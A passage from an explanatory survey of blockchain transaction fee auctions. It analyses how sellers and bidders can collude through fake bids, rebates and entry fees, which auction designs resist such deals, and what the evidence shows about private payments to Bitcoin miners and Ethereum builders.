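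They suggest estimating h and the median from recent blocks. Setting the threshold at h/4 leaves room for error. In their example, only 70% of the expected honest bidders turn up and only 40% of those are willing to pay the price, so the expected number of buyers is 0.28h, still above the threshold.

That margin is safe only when h is large. If h is 100, the threshold is 25 buyers and the expected number is 28, so the honest buyers fall short about one time in five. A fake bid then costs the committee 10, but about 6% of the time it supplies the one missing buyer and brings in 250, for an average net gain of about 5. A colluding buyer who values a place at 9.9 could replace the fake bid at a cost of 0.1.

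## Which milder demands on side deals leave room for revenue?

Under 1-SCP, a side deal counts as profitable if it raises the partners' joint utility. This test suits partners who know each other's values and trust each other to share the gain, such as a seller who also bids. Side deals are harder between strangers, because a bidder can lie about their value to get a rebate. For example, if the seller posts a price of 5 and gives C, who values the item at 3, a rebate of 3.5, A can also claim to value it at 3 and pay 1.5 instead of 5. Whether the rebate is profitable then depends on how many bidders are like A and how many are like C.

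An auction can earn revenue if it only has to withstand side deals between partners who are wary of each other. It can also earn revenue if partners are allowed to profit from a deal but not to harm outsiders without loss to themselves, provided that a committee runs the auction.

### An auction outside the auction

Ganesh and colleagues assume that each bidder does what is best for them on average, given how the others behave, even when dealing with the seller. The seller can announce any private arrangement and commit to its rules. It then uses the bidders' replies to decide which bids to drop, which fake bids to add, what each participant should bid, and what each should pay on the side. Anyone can ignore the arrangement and bid in the official auction as usual. An auction is *off-chain influence-proof*, or influence-proof for short, if no such arrangement earns the seller more on average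 than following the official rules.

A side deal can replace the official auction almost entirely. In one of their examples, the highest bidder wins at the second-highest bid, all values are below 1, and the seller receives only the square of the price. At a price of 0.8, the seller receives 0.64 and the protocol burns 0.16. The seller can hold its own second-price auction in private, collect the 0.8, drop every bid except the winner's, and tell the winner to bid zero in the official auction, which leaves the protocol nothing to burn.

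EIP-1559 fails the test even when there is room for everyone, because the seller can threaten to exclude bidders who don't pay an entry fee. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the base fee is 1/2. If the seller demands an entry fee of 1/4, the quarter of bidders with values above 3/4 pay it, so the seller earns an average of 1/16 per bidder instead of nothing. On Ethereum the seller can demand the fee as a tip, so it doesn't need a private channel.

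### Virtual values and the right burn

To find auctions that pass, we need to know how much an outside arrangement could earn. Myerson's *virtual value* gives the answer. For a bidder with value v it is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F(v) is the share of bidders whose value is v or less, and f(v) is the density of bidders at v. Imagine a seller who lowers a posted price slightly from v. Each new buyer brings in v, but every existing buyer, a share of 1 − F(v), now pays a little less. Spread over the new buyers, that loss comes to (1 − F(v))/f(v) each. The virtual value is therefore what a sale to someone with value v adds to revenue, after allowing for the discount to everyone with a higher value.

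If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is φ(v) = 2v − 1. A bidder with a value of 0.9 has a virtual value of 0.8, and a bidder with a value of 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4. The virtual value is zero at 1/2, the price that earns the most from a lone bidder.

Myerson proved that in any equilibrium where a bidder with no chance of winning pays nothing, average revenue equals the average sum of the winners' virtual values. For example, a single bidder whose value v is uniform on [0, 1] has virtual value 2v − 1. If the seller posts a price p, the bidder buys when v is at least p, and integrating 2v − 1 from p to 1 gives p(1 − p), the price times the chance of a sale.

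In their 2025 paper, Ganesh and colleagues use this theorem to find the burn that makes a posted price influence-proof. Suppose there is room for everyone, the price is Q, and the protocol burns B for each sale. The burn works like a production cost for the seller. Whatever arrangement the seller sets up, a sale to a bidder with value v adds φ(v) − B to its average revenue. If φ rises with v, as it does for the uniform and exponential distributions, the seller does best by selling to everyone with φ(v) of at least B and to nobody else. The official rules sell to everyone with a value of at least Q. The two groups are the same only if

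B = φ(Q).

For values between 0 and 1, this gives the following prices and burns.

| Price Q | Burn φ(Q) | Seller keeps | Average revenue per bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.14 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.06 |
| 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 0.02 |

If the burn is too small, the seller offers rebates. With a price of 3/4 and a burn of 1/4, the seller would rather sell at 5/8, so it returns 1/8 to every buyer and raises its average revenue from 0.125 to about 0.14. If the burn is too large, the seller charges an entry fee. The seller always gains from a fee when the price is below 1/2, because the virtual value at that price is negative and the protocol cannot burn a negative amount.

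EIP-1559 always burns too much, because it burns the whole price Q, and φ(Q) is less than Q at every price anyone might pay. With a base fee of 1/2, the entry fee of 1/4 brings the total price to 3/4, of which the protocol burns 1/2. The influence-proof auction in the table's third row has the same outcome, but it makes the seller's extra charge official, so buyers know the full price in advance and the seller has nobody to threaten.

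The protocol needs to know the distribution of values to set the right burn. It could estimate the distribution from earlier bids, but sellers would have a reason to distort the estimate. Suppose the price is 3/4. If 3/4 appeared to be the revenue-maximizing price, its virtual value would be zero and the protocol would burn nothing. The seller can create this appearance by paying small bribes to bidders with values below 3/4, who would not win anyway, to lower their bids. Estimates from past data also fail when demand changes suddenly, such as when a popular NFT collection goes on sale.

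### A second-price auction with encrypted bids

Another way is to let the seller, who may have market information that the protocol lacks, choose the price. In the cryptographic second-price auction that Ganesh and colleagues recommend, bidders send encrypted bids. Without reading them, the seller decides which to enter, adds any fake bids, and sets a reserve. The bids are then decrypted, and the highest wins if it meets the reserve. The winner pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid, and the seller keeps all of it.

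Truthful bidding is still the best choice for every bidder, but the seller can no longer place a fake bid just below the highest one. A fake bid chosen without seeing the other bids only acts as a reserve, and the seller can set the best reserve openly. This requires a looser definition of honest behaviour than the earlier seller-proofness condition, because a seller who sets any reserve in advance now counts as following the rules.

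A second-price auction with the best reserve is influence-proof when bidders' values are independent, come from the same distribution and have rising virtual values. Myerson also showed that, under these conditions, this auction earns at least as much as any equilibrium of any other auction. An outside arrangement is itself an auction, so it cannot earn the seller more. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller earns 5/12 on average, which is the maximum.

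This argument does not depend on encryption. A second-price auction with readable bids and a reserve set by the seller is also influence-proof, because under the test, the seller commits to its arrangement before the bidders respond. Encryption stops a seller who has made no such commitment from raising the reserve after seeing the highest bid.

In 2025, Ganesh and colleagues proved that if an auction's rules must be set without knowledge of the distribution of bidders' values, the auction needs both encryption and guidance from the seller. Suppose values lie between 0 and 20 and the only bid is 0.9. The best reserve is 10, so the item should go unsold. If the bid were not encrypted, the seller would read it and falsely report that values lie between 0 and 1, and the protocol would then sell the item at 1/2. Without guidance, the protocol has no basis for accepting or rejecting the bid.

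### What a trusted partner can still do

The encrypted auction does not prevent profitable collusion when the seller knows a bidder's value. Suppose B's value is 0.6 and A's is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If B bids honestly, the seller and B have a joint utility of 0.6. If B bids 0.8 instead, B wins four times in five and A otherwise pays 0.8, so their joint utility averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. In general, the colluding bidder's best bid is the one whose virtual value equals that bidder's real value.

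If the seller does not know B's value, the same deal loses money. Bidding 0.8 costs a bidder with a value of 0.6 only 0.02 on average and earns the seller 0.06, so the seller might offer B 0.03 to do it. But anyone with a value above about 0.56 would accept, including someone with a value of 0.8, who would have bid 0.8 anyway. Averaged over everyone who accepts, the deal raises the auction's revenue by only about 0.013, less than half of what the seller pays for it. Ganesh and colleagues show that every such contract fails in this auction, because an auction combined with a contract with a strategic bidder is itself an auction, and the seller already earns the most that any auction could.

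They argue that this protection may be enough. The full test suits a seller who is also a bidder, as when a currency exchange assembles blocks and pays for its own transactions in them. It may be too strict when the seller and a trader have separate interests and need a contract to collude. Even when the seller bids for itself, the other bidders do best by bidding truthfully, though they may pay more.

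No auction can be strategy-proof, seller-proof, influence-proof and resistant to a trusted partner unless it almost never sells. This is true even with enough items for everyone, the case in which EIP-1559 met all the older conditions. The proof uses an earlier result that when the other three conditions hold, the seller's average revenue doesn't depend on the number of bidders or on any one bid. The seller therefore loses nothing by excluding a particular bidder. Suppose the posted price is 1/2, the payment is burned, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the bidder's expected gain is 1/8. The seller demands half of that, 1/16, as an entry fee. The bidder pays if their value is at least 9/16, and the seller is better off.

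An influence-proof auction must therefore give every bidder an expected gain of zero. But if a bidder with a value of 0.7 had any chance of winning, one with a value of 0.8 could bid 0.7 and expect a gain. So nobody can win except perhaps a bidder with the highest possible value.

### Influence-proofness with one item

The posted price with a matching burn needs an item for every willing buyer. Ganesh and colleagues prove that with only one item, no auction that has readable bids and uses no lottery can be strategy-proof, seller-proof and influence-proof at once. Influence-proofness requires the item to go to the highest bidder whenever that bidder's virtual value exceeds a fixed burn. Strategy-proofness then makes the winner pay the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid, so the seller can raise the price with a losing fake bid, as in any second-price auction with readable bids.

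A lottery avoids this if values have an upper limit. It resembles the earlier lottery that withstood deals among all the parties together, except that the burn matches the virtual value of the lowest eligible bid instead of the bid itself. One version gives the highest eligible bidder a chance of 1/2, the second-highest 1/6, the third-highest 1/12, and so on, and these chances add up to at most 1. In one example, values lie between 0 and 1, only bids of at least 0.8 are eligible, and the protocol burns 0.6 times the total chance of a sale.

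If A bids 0.95 alone, A pays 0.4 on average, of which the protocol burns 0.3 and the seller keeps 0.1. A fake bid just under 0.95 would raise A's average payment by 0.05 but add 0.1 to the average burn, leaving the seller 0.05 worse off.

With two bidders, this protection reduces the seller's average revenue to about 0.04, compared with 0.42 in the encrypted auction, and the item usually goes unsold. Ganesh and colleagues call their construction complex and probably impractical. They do not know whether some other lottery could sell one item when values have no limit.

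### When both partners must want the deal

Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, set conditions on the side deal instead of on the seller's revenue. A deal counts only if each partner does best by being truthful within it and expects, before the bidders learn their values, to be at least as well off as without it.

In one of the paper's examples, the price is 10, which the seller keeps, and the only buyer values the item at 5. The buyer bids 10 and the seller returns 6, so the seller earns 4 and the buyer gains 1. A buyer who values the item at 20 would pretend to value it at 5 and gain 16 instead of 10, so the deal does not count. If the seller instead returns 5 to everyone who values the item at 5 or more, nobody has a reason to lie, because the deal lowers the price to 5.

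Buyers always like this second deal, but the seller may not. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a price of 10 earns the seller 5 on average and a price of 5 earns 3.75, so the seller refuses. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 12, a price of 10 earns 1.67 and a price of 5 earns 2.92, so both the buyer and the seller accept, and the original auction fails the test.

With a lone bidder, a posted price passes as long as the seller would not gain by lowering it. For values between 0 and 20, the seller can keep any price up to 10 and earn between 0 and 5, the most that any auction could earn. When part of the price is burned, φ(Q) must be no larger than the burn. Influence-proofness requires the two to be equal, because it also considers entry fees, which buyers would never agree to on average. A burned posted price for a lone buyer therefore passes this test but fails the influence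 test.

Ferreira and colleagues show that the seller's revenue must again be zero if a deal only has to be truthful and need not benefit the seller. The partners could then agree to return the buyer's whole payment except the burn, which would raise their joint utility but leave the seller worse off. A self-interested seller would not sign such a deal.

These results cover only the case of one bidder. With several bidders, the seller could offer a side deal that runs a second-price auction among everyone willing to pay the posted price. The bidders would be truthful, but this deal would not count either, because the seller could invent a rival bid to raise the price. Ferreira and colleagues do not work out which auctions for several bidders withstand every deal that does count.

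### Allowing gains but not free harm

In a second-price auction, B can make A pay more by raising a losing bid, and this costs B nothing even if the seller doesn't share the gain. Strategy-proofness allows this because B doesn't gain from it. To rule it out, Zhang and colleagues propose *rational-harm-proofness*, which requires that if a deviation leaves the people who deviate at least as well off as honest play would, it leaves no honest participant worse off.

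Their formal definition uses a strict inequality here, which would cover only deviations that make the deviators better off. But their explanation and examples include deviations that break even, and they give the version limited to strict gains a separate name, weak rational-harm-proofness. The intended condition is therefore "at least as well off."

The condition applies to a single bidder, to the seller alone, and to the seller together with some bidders. A single bidder may still reduce the seller's revenue by staying away from the sale, since that is an ordinary choice.

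This property and resistance to profitable cheating are independent. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but B can hurt A without losing anything. If everyone bids truthfully in a first-price auction, every bidder has a utility of zero, so nobody can make a bidder worse off, but A gains by bidding less than 10. Protection that assumes honest bidding is of little use if nobody bids honestly, so Zhang and colleagues want both properties. They drop only the requirement that every deal between the seller and bidders be unprofitable, because Shi and colleagues proved that this requirement leaves bidders with no gain when supply is limited.

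### Three properties out of four

With an ordinary seller and limited supply, Zhang and colleagues prove that an auction cannot combine

- strategy-proofness;
- seller-proofness;
- rational-harm-proofness against the seller and one bidder;
- positive revenue.

If it has the first three, it sells nothing when there are more bids than items, and the seller always earns zero.

Suppose there is one item and no lottery, several people bid at most 8 each, and A wins. A pays at most 8 and, by the payment identity, would also win at the same price with a bid of 10. Now let A bid 10, and add a new bidder, D, who values the item at 9. There are three possibilities.

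- **A still wins and pays at most 8.** The seller can drop A's bid, let D bid 10 in A's place and add a fake bid of 9. The auction receives the same list of numbers, so D wins something worth 9 for at most 8. A loses out.
- **A no longer wins, or pays more, and D loses.** Before D arrived, the seller and one of the losers could have entered a fake bid of 9 and hurt A. The fake bid loses and costs nothing. Seller-proofness keeps the seller's revenue the same, since otherwise the seller would either add such a bid or drop a real one.
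- **D wins.** The same reasoning applies to any newcomer with a value between 8 and 10, so D's threshold is at most 8, and D pays no more than that. A can now take D's place. The seller drops D's bid, A bids 9, and a fake bid of 10 fills A's old place. A gains at least 2 and D loses out.

In each case, the seller and one bidder can hurt someone else without making themselves worse off, so the auction cannot sell when two or more people bid. With several items, the proof keeps adding new bidders until there are more winners than items. With a lottery, the proof first shows that the number of people who can expect to gain is at most the number of items.

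Revenue from a lone bidder must also be zero. If the seller earned 5 when only A bid, then whenever A and someone else both bid and nothing sold, the seller would drop the other bid and collect the 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that revenue stays at zero even if the auction only has to prevent harm from deviations that strictly benefit the deviators.

They also prove that any three of the four properties are compatible. Simple rules show this for one item.

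| Rule | Strategy-proof | Seller-proof | No free harm by seller and one bidder | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at 5 if exactly one person bids, and burn the 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sell at 5 if exactly one person bids, and the seller keeps the 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sell at 5 to a random willing bidder, and the seller keeps the 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First-price auction | no | yes | yes | yes |

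The rules that sell only to a lone bidder protect outsiders only because nobody gets the item whenever there is an outsider to hurt. If the seller keeps the 5, it is tempted to drop one of two bids and sell to the other person. If the protocol burns the 5, the seller gains nothing by dropping a bid, but it can still add a worthless fake bid and stop a sale to A at no cost. Requiring protection against the seller acting alone as well therefore leaves only the auction that never sells.

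### Revenue with a committee

These proofs rely on the seller's power to leave out bids for free, which a committee member does not have. With a committee, Zhang and colleagues meet every requirement on their list. Like Shi and colleagues, they draw the winner at random from everyone who bids at least 5. But they give the committee a fixed amount for each sale, up to the full 5, instead of burning the whole payment.

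The committee earns the same whoever wins and however many people bid, so once A has bid, no fake or inflated bid can raise its revenue. Suppose a committee member and C, who values the item at 3, agree that C will bid 5 to reduce A's chance of winning. C wins half the time and loses 2 on each win, so their joint utility falls by 1 on average. A fake bid would lose them more, because whoever entered it pays 5 for nothing if it wins.

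A committee member and a lone bidder whose value is just under 5 can still profit by sharing the revenue. Their deal also earns the other members more and leaves no bidder worse off, so the auction passes the harm test even though it fails 1-SCP. That failure is why it can earn revenue that Chung and Shi's theorem would otherwise rule out.

It also sells the item more often than Shi and colleagues' version with blank entries in the draw, because the item always goes to A or B. It limits whom colluders can hurt, whereas the version with blank entries limits how much they can gain.

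The lottery is necessary. If the rules instead used the size of the bids to choose between A and B, A's threshold would have to depend on B's bid, because otherwise both could qualify for the one item. B could then raise A's price for free by raising a losing bid. Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with a committee, no strategy-proof auction that protects bidders from each other can sell without a lottery when there are more bids than items.

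The guarantee covers deals between a minority of the committee and at most as many bidders as there are items, so at most one bidder in a single-item auction. The auction needs a way to stop anyone from leaving out bids, and a random draw that nobody can bias, held after the list of bids is final. The bids don't have to be secret.

### Which deals each demand rules out

The demands protect different people. In the table, a partner is a bidder whose value the seller knows and who keeps to the deal.

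| What the seller does | 1-SCP | Influence-proofness | Rational-harm-proofness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands an entry fee and drops anyone who refuses | allows it | rules it out | rules out dropping bids for free |
| Gives a partner a rebate when nobody else wants the item | rules it out | allows it | allows it |
| Has a losing partner bid higher so that the winner pays more | rules it out | allows it | rules it out |
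| Drops a rival's bid so that a partner wins | rules it out | allows it | rules it out |

A bidder who only wants to be sure that the published price is the full price needs influence-proofness, while one who competes with the seller's own customers needs protection against partners. For example, an exchange that both assembles blocks and sends in its customers' transactions may know what many of those transactions are worth, and the encrypted second-price auction would let it use that knowledge against everyone else.

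Rational-harm-proofness does not model private payments such as entry fees, but it is relevant to the threat behind them, which is that the seller will drop a bid unless the bidder pays. Under EIP-1559, the seller can drop A's bid without losing anything. If the seller instead earned 5 from a sale to a lone bidder, dropping that bid would cost it 5.

It also allows attacks that harm others at some loss to the attacker, however small. Blockchain researchers call this griefing and measure it by comparing the victim's loss with the attacker's. Suppose A is the only real bidder in the committee auction, the price is 5, and A values the item at 100. An outsider who enters one fake bid of 5 halves A's chance of winning. On average, the outsider loses 2.5 and A loses 47.5. A business rival might accept that loss to hurt A, but the auction still counts as rational-harm-proof because the fake bid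 lowers the outsider's own utility in the model.

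## How are side deals between sellers and bidders made in practice?

On Bitcoin and Ethereum, some users privately pay whoever assembles the next block. Most are buying a place in the block, sometimes on better terms than the public auction offers. Raising a losing bid would not change what winners pay, because on both networks they pay their own bids or a price fixed in advance. Evidence from these networks therefore cannot show how common deals to raise the price would be under a strategy-proof auction.

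### Paying a Bitcoin miner privately

Bitcoin still runs a first-price auction, and miners usually fill their blocks with the transactions that pay the most per byte. Most miners work in pools, whose operators choose the transactions. Bitcoin Optech's *Out-of-band fees* describes how a user whose transaction is stuck because its fee is too low can contact a miner directly and pay for a place in a block. The payment need not be in bitcoin.

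In July 2024, Mempool, a website that tracks Bitcoin transactions, turned this into a retail service. According to The Block's *Mempool explorer launches service to expedite unconfirmed bitcoin transactions* (2024), a customer picks a waiting transaction and pays an extra miner fee and a service charge, for example through Apple Pay. Mempool forwards the request to its partner pools, which can choose to treat the transaction as if it carried the higher fee. Because the pools can decline, their promise is not binding in the way the theory assumes. The five pools that joined at the launch had about 40% of Bitcoin's computing power, so the request reached less than half of that power, while a higher public fee would reach all of it.

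Messias, Alzayat and colleagues (2021), in *Selfish & Opaque Transaction Ordering in the Bitcoin Blockchain*, looked up the private price that one pool, BTC.com, would charge to speed up each transaction in a snapshot of the waiting list. The price was so high that adding the same money to the public fee would have put the transaction ahead of all the others. They suggest two reasons why someone might still pay privately. The person receiving a payment may want it to go through sooner but cannot control the fee that the sender attached. A sender may also want to hide what they are willing to pay, so that competing users do not raise their own fees.

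The pool's reason for taking private fees is simpler. A public fee goes to whichever pool mines the transaction, and BTC.com mined about 12% of blocks in 2020, so it could expect to collect such a fee about one time in eight. The pool keeps a private fee even if another pool mines the transaction. The theory of a single auction leaves out this gain because such an auction has only one seller.

### Finding private payments in public records

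Private payments are detectable when they move a transaction up in its block. Messias and colleagues ranked the transactions in each block by public fee and compared that ranking with their actual order. If a transaction ranks in the bottom 1% by fee but appears in the top 1% of the block, its sender probably made a private payment.

The mining pool BTC.com let anyone look up whether it had accelerated a particular transaction, so Messias and colleagues could check their method against the pool's answers. The pool mined 13.4 million transactions in 2020.

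| Places gained, as a share of the block | Transactions | Had paid BTC.com | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 1,108 | 720 | 65% |
| 90% or more | 5,365 | 972 | 18% |
| 50% or more | 95,282 | 1,007 | 1% |
| 1% or more | 657,423 | 1,029 | 0.2% |

The strictest version of the test finds 70% of the 1,029 known cases, but nobody had paid for this service on a third of the transactions it flags. The senders of those transactions may have had some other arrangement with the pool. A random sample of 1,000 of the pool's transactions contained no accelerated ones. About one in 13,000 of the transactions that BTC.com mined were known to be accelerated.

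In July 2023, BitMEX Research compared the fees in actual blocks with those in blocks its own computer would have assembled. A pool that gives space to transactions with low public fees should collect less in public fees than expected. No Bullshit Bitcoin's *Miner Fee Gathering Capability* quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that private payments were then a major concern.

Both methods detect only deals that put a low-fee transaction where a higher-fee one should be. If a user attached a high public fee and the pool refunded half of it by bank transfer, as in the rebate deal from the theory, the blockchain would show no sign of the deal.

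### Standing arrangements with one miner

Some users never enter the public auction. *BlockSci* (2017) describes two weeks of blocks from the middle of that year. About 29% of the unusually low-fee transactions that miners accepted paid no fee and had not appeared on the public network beforehand, probably because the sender had a private relationship with the miner. Coinbase, a currency exchange, was one company that did not always broadcast its transactions.

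Lehar and Moravvej-Hamedani (2024), in *Private Settlement in Blockchain Systems*, looked for such relationships in transactions from all of 2021. They recorded the public list of waiting transactions every minute and found that 5.7 million of the year's 97.6 million transactions, or 5.9%, were mined without ever appearing on it. They grouped wallet addresses that seemed to belong to the same user. An average of 1.02 miners processed a private user's transactions, compared with 9.73 for an ordinary user. Private users paid 19% less for the same amount of space.

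Lehar and Moravvej-Hamedani report an average of 566 transactions per private user and 35 per ordinary user, but 97.6 million transactions divided among the 59 million users they identified comes to fewer than two each. The reported averages presumably give more weight to active users. If so, the result is striking, because even five transactions from one user would rarely all go to the same miner by chance. For the largest pool, which mines about 15% of blocks, the probability of getting all five is 0.15 to the fifth power, or less than one in 10,000. A minute-by-minute record may miss a few public transactions that miners took quickly, but that would not explain why the same miner took them all.

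Lehar and Moravvej-Hamedani explain the discount as a form of insurance. Suppose a block brings in fees of f or 0 with equal probability, and a miner who finds ν blocks loses an extra amount l if all of them bring in nothing, perhaps because it has to borrow to pay for electricity. The chance of that is 1/2^ν. The miner expects νf/2 − l/2^ν from the public auction and νc from a contract that pays a fixed c per block, so the lowest acceptable payment is

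c = f/2 − l/(ν·2^ν).

With f = 5 and l = 10, a miner who finds two blocks would accept 1.25 per block, half of the average public revenue of 2.5, while a miner who finds five would want 2.44 per block. Small miners should therefore offer the largest discounts, and in the data they were the most likely to process private transactions. Users with a steady need for block space, such as exchanges, benefit from these deals.

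Such a contract benefits both sides even though Bitcoin uses a first-price auction, which is proof against side deals when people bid their values. That guarantee covers only gains in expected money, and here the partners gain by reducing risk.

More recent evidence is indirect. Kumar (2026), in *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?*, examined transactions that carry more data than most computers on the network would pass on before October 2025. Between January 2024 and that date, F2Pool and MARA were the only pools that mined them in volume. MARA sells direct submission under the name Slipstream. The two pools mined 12,016 transactions with one large piece of data and 8,485 with several pieces. From June 2024 onwards, fees from these transactions made up only 0.24% of the two pools' fee income. Kumar points out that privately and publicly received transactions look the same on the blockchain,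 so the counts do not show how many senders made a deal.

There is also little to gain at the moment. The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) put miners' 2025 revenue at about $17.2 billion, with about 1% from fees, down from about 7% the year before. Galaxy's *Where Did All the Fees Go?* reported in August 2025 that the share of blocks with unused space had at times reached nearly half. Users don't need to pay for priority in those blocks because there is room for every transaction.

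### Private deals with Ethereum's block builders

On Ethereum, two parties now share the seller's role. The network chooses a *proposer* to add the next block, and specialised firms called *builders* assemble candidate blocks and bid to have the proposer choose theirs. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this arrangement accounted for more than 92.5% of blocks as of December 2025. Traders called *searchers* look for profitable trades and send them privately to builders.

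A trade is worth more to a builder if no other builder has it. Suppose public transactions pay 10 to whoever builds the block, and a searcher has a trade that can pay 4. If the searcher sends it to every builder, competition pushes the winning bid up to about 14, and the proposer gets nearly all the value. If the searcher sends it to only one builder, that builder can win with a bid just over 10, which leaves almost 4 for the builder and the searcher to share at the proposer's expense.

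Searchers pay builders through the ordinary tip or through a direct payment, which a smart contract can make. The contract can enforce the deal without any trust in the payment itself:

1. The searcher writes a contract that carries out the trade and then checks the result, such as whether it has gained enough coins.
2. If the result is good enough, the contract pays the builder the agreed amount.
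3. If not, the contract cancels everything it has done, including the payment. The searcher then owes at most the ordinary fee for a failed transaction.

The trade and the payment are in the same transaction, so neither can happen without the other. B could enforce the switching deal in the same way, with a contract that pays the seller only if B gets the item.

A contract cannot stop a builder from reading a searcher's trade and making it for itself, so searchers have to rely on the builder's wish to keep their business. Proposers could steal trades in the same way, so an intermediary called a *relay* keeps the contents of the winning block hidden until the proposer has committed to it. The proposer and the builders both have to trust the relay.

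The assumption that colluders know each other's values holds for some of these trades. If a searcher buys a coin on one Ethereum exchange and sells it on another in the same block, the builder can run the transaction and see the exact profit. If the searcher sells the coin on an outside exchange such as Binance, the builder sees only half of the trade, so the searcher can understate the profit when agreeing on a price. Zhang, Liu and colleagues identified 322 streams of transactions of this second type, which supplied 23% of builders' trading revenue between September 2023 and August 2025.

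### How exclusive are the deals?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues grouped Ethereum's transactions into 164,249 streams, each directed at one contract, and compared how each stream divided its payments among builders with how the whole market did. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is builder i's share of the stream's payments and qᵢ is its share of the market. If three builders have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, a stream that pays them in those proportions scores zero. A stream that pays only the smallest builder scores ln 5, or 1.61, and one that pays only the largest scores ln 2, or 0.69. Multiplying the score by the stream's total payments keeps small streams from looking exclusive by accident.

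One study found 75 exclusive streams, which supplied 71% of builders' trading revenue. Earlier studies had missed 68 of them, including some that were active in periods those studies covered closely, so the number of deals researchers find depends on their methods.

The blockchain records only winning blocks, so it cannot show whether a searcher also sent the same trade to builders who lost. Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, instead used a relay's record of 15,097 proposed blocks, nearly all of which lost, from eight minutes on 3 December 2024. They counted a transaction as exclusive if it appeared only in one builder's blocks and never on the public network. Of the 5,576 transactions that reached the blockchain, 642 were exclusive, and these paid 84% of the fees. The exclusive share of fees is 77% if near-copies sent to different builders do not count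 as exclusive.

Yet senders who dealt with only one builder supplied 7% to 8.4% of the value of these exclusive transactions. Most of the value came from senders who gave different transactions to different builders. Side deals evidently don't need a lasting partnership, as one would expect if contracts handle the payments. The sample is small, though, and covers only 28% of the blocks that builders submitted to the major relays in the auctions for which it has data. Some transactions that look exclusive may have appeared in other builders' blocks that this relay never received.

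Exclusivity can also hurt the sender. Pahari and Canidio found 12 transactions, apparently from ordinary users, that only one builder had at first and that later appeared on the public network. The transactions were delayed, and an attacker exploited one by trading just before and just after it. Pahari and Canidio suspect that a service meant to protect users had shared the transactions with a single builder.

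### Sellers who act for themselves

Some sellers favour their own bids. Messias and colleagues found that ViaBTC, which mined 6.8% of Bitcoin's blocks in 2020, mined 412 of the 720 blocks that contained transactions to or from its own wallets. At that rate it would have mined about 49. It also placed those transactions far higher in the blocks than their fees would have put them. The seller and the bidder are the same firm here, which is the case 1-SCP fits best.

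ViaBTC also seems to have helped other pools. It mined 140 of the 1,343 blocks that contained transactions of its rival SlushPool, compared with an expected 91. Messias and colleagues call this collusion, but the blocks do not show whether SlushPool gave anything in return.

Other sellers raise prices without any partner. Lehar and Parlour (2025), in *Market Power and the Bitcoin Protocol*, find that Bitcoin blocks were rarely full even when users were waiting to pay for space. They argue that mining pools held back space so that users would offer higher fees. Outside blockchains, a US federal court found in August 2024 that Google had raised the prices of its search ads by adjusting its auctions. One adjustment, called squashing, made the runner-up more competitive, so the winner paid more. Squashing has the same effect as a fake bid, but it doesn't require any advertiser's agreement.

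In a list of bids, a seller's fake bid looks the same as a real bid that a colluding bidder has raised. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know who placed the losing bid and whether they wanted the item.

### Officials who change sealed bids

In public procurement, a government body auctions a job to the firm that bids lowest. The official who opens the bids can cheat to help a favoured firm. Suppose that firm bids 90 and the next-lowest bid is 100. The official reads the favoured bid last and announces it as 99. The firm still wins and receives 9 more, which it can share with the official.

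This first-price auction should be proof against side deals only if the colluding seller is the one who gains or loses the money. Here the public pays the extra 9 and the official loses nothing, so an auction that is proof against side deals with its owner can still be open to side deals with the staff who run it.

The New York City School Construction Authority awarded about $1 billion of contracts a year through sealed bids, and one of the officials running its auctions rigged some of them. Ingraham (2005), in *A Test for Collusion between a Bidder and an Auctioneer*, compared the auctions known to have been rigged with all the others and found that the cheating had significantly distorted the bids. Ingraham then compared bidding in particular officials' auctions before and after the scandal became public. For two officials the change was significant at the 10% level, so the cheating may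 have gone beyond the official who was charged. This evidence is weak, because an honest official's auctions would show such a change by chance about one time in ten.

Ingraham's test also depended on a scandal, which provided confirmed cases to compare with the rest and a date at which behaviour should have changed. The known cases are the ones that somebody exposed, so we cannot tell from them how many others there were.

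Partners in a deal like this cannot ask a court to enforce it, so they have to rely on future dealings. Justia's *Conspiracies to Prevent Competitive Bidding or Competitive Offering on Public Contracts* (2020) reproduces a New York law against knowingly agreeing with another person to submit a fraudulent or collusive bid for public work. Rings of bidders also rely on future dealings. If a member cheats, the others punish it by underbidding in later auctions. Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, find that minimum prices in Japanese public procurement weakened such rings by limiting how severely they could punish cheaters. An official who moves to another job can no longer reward or punish anyone, and a firm that has never bribed an official takes a serious risk by making the first offer. On Ethereum, partners can make the same deal with a few lines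 of code and without knowing each other.
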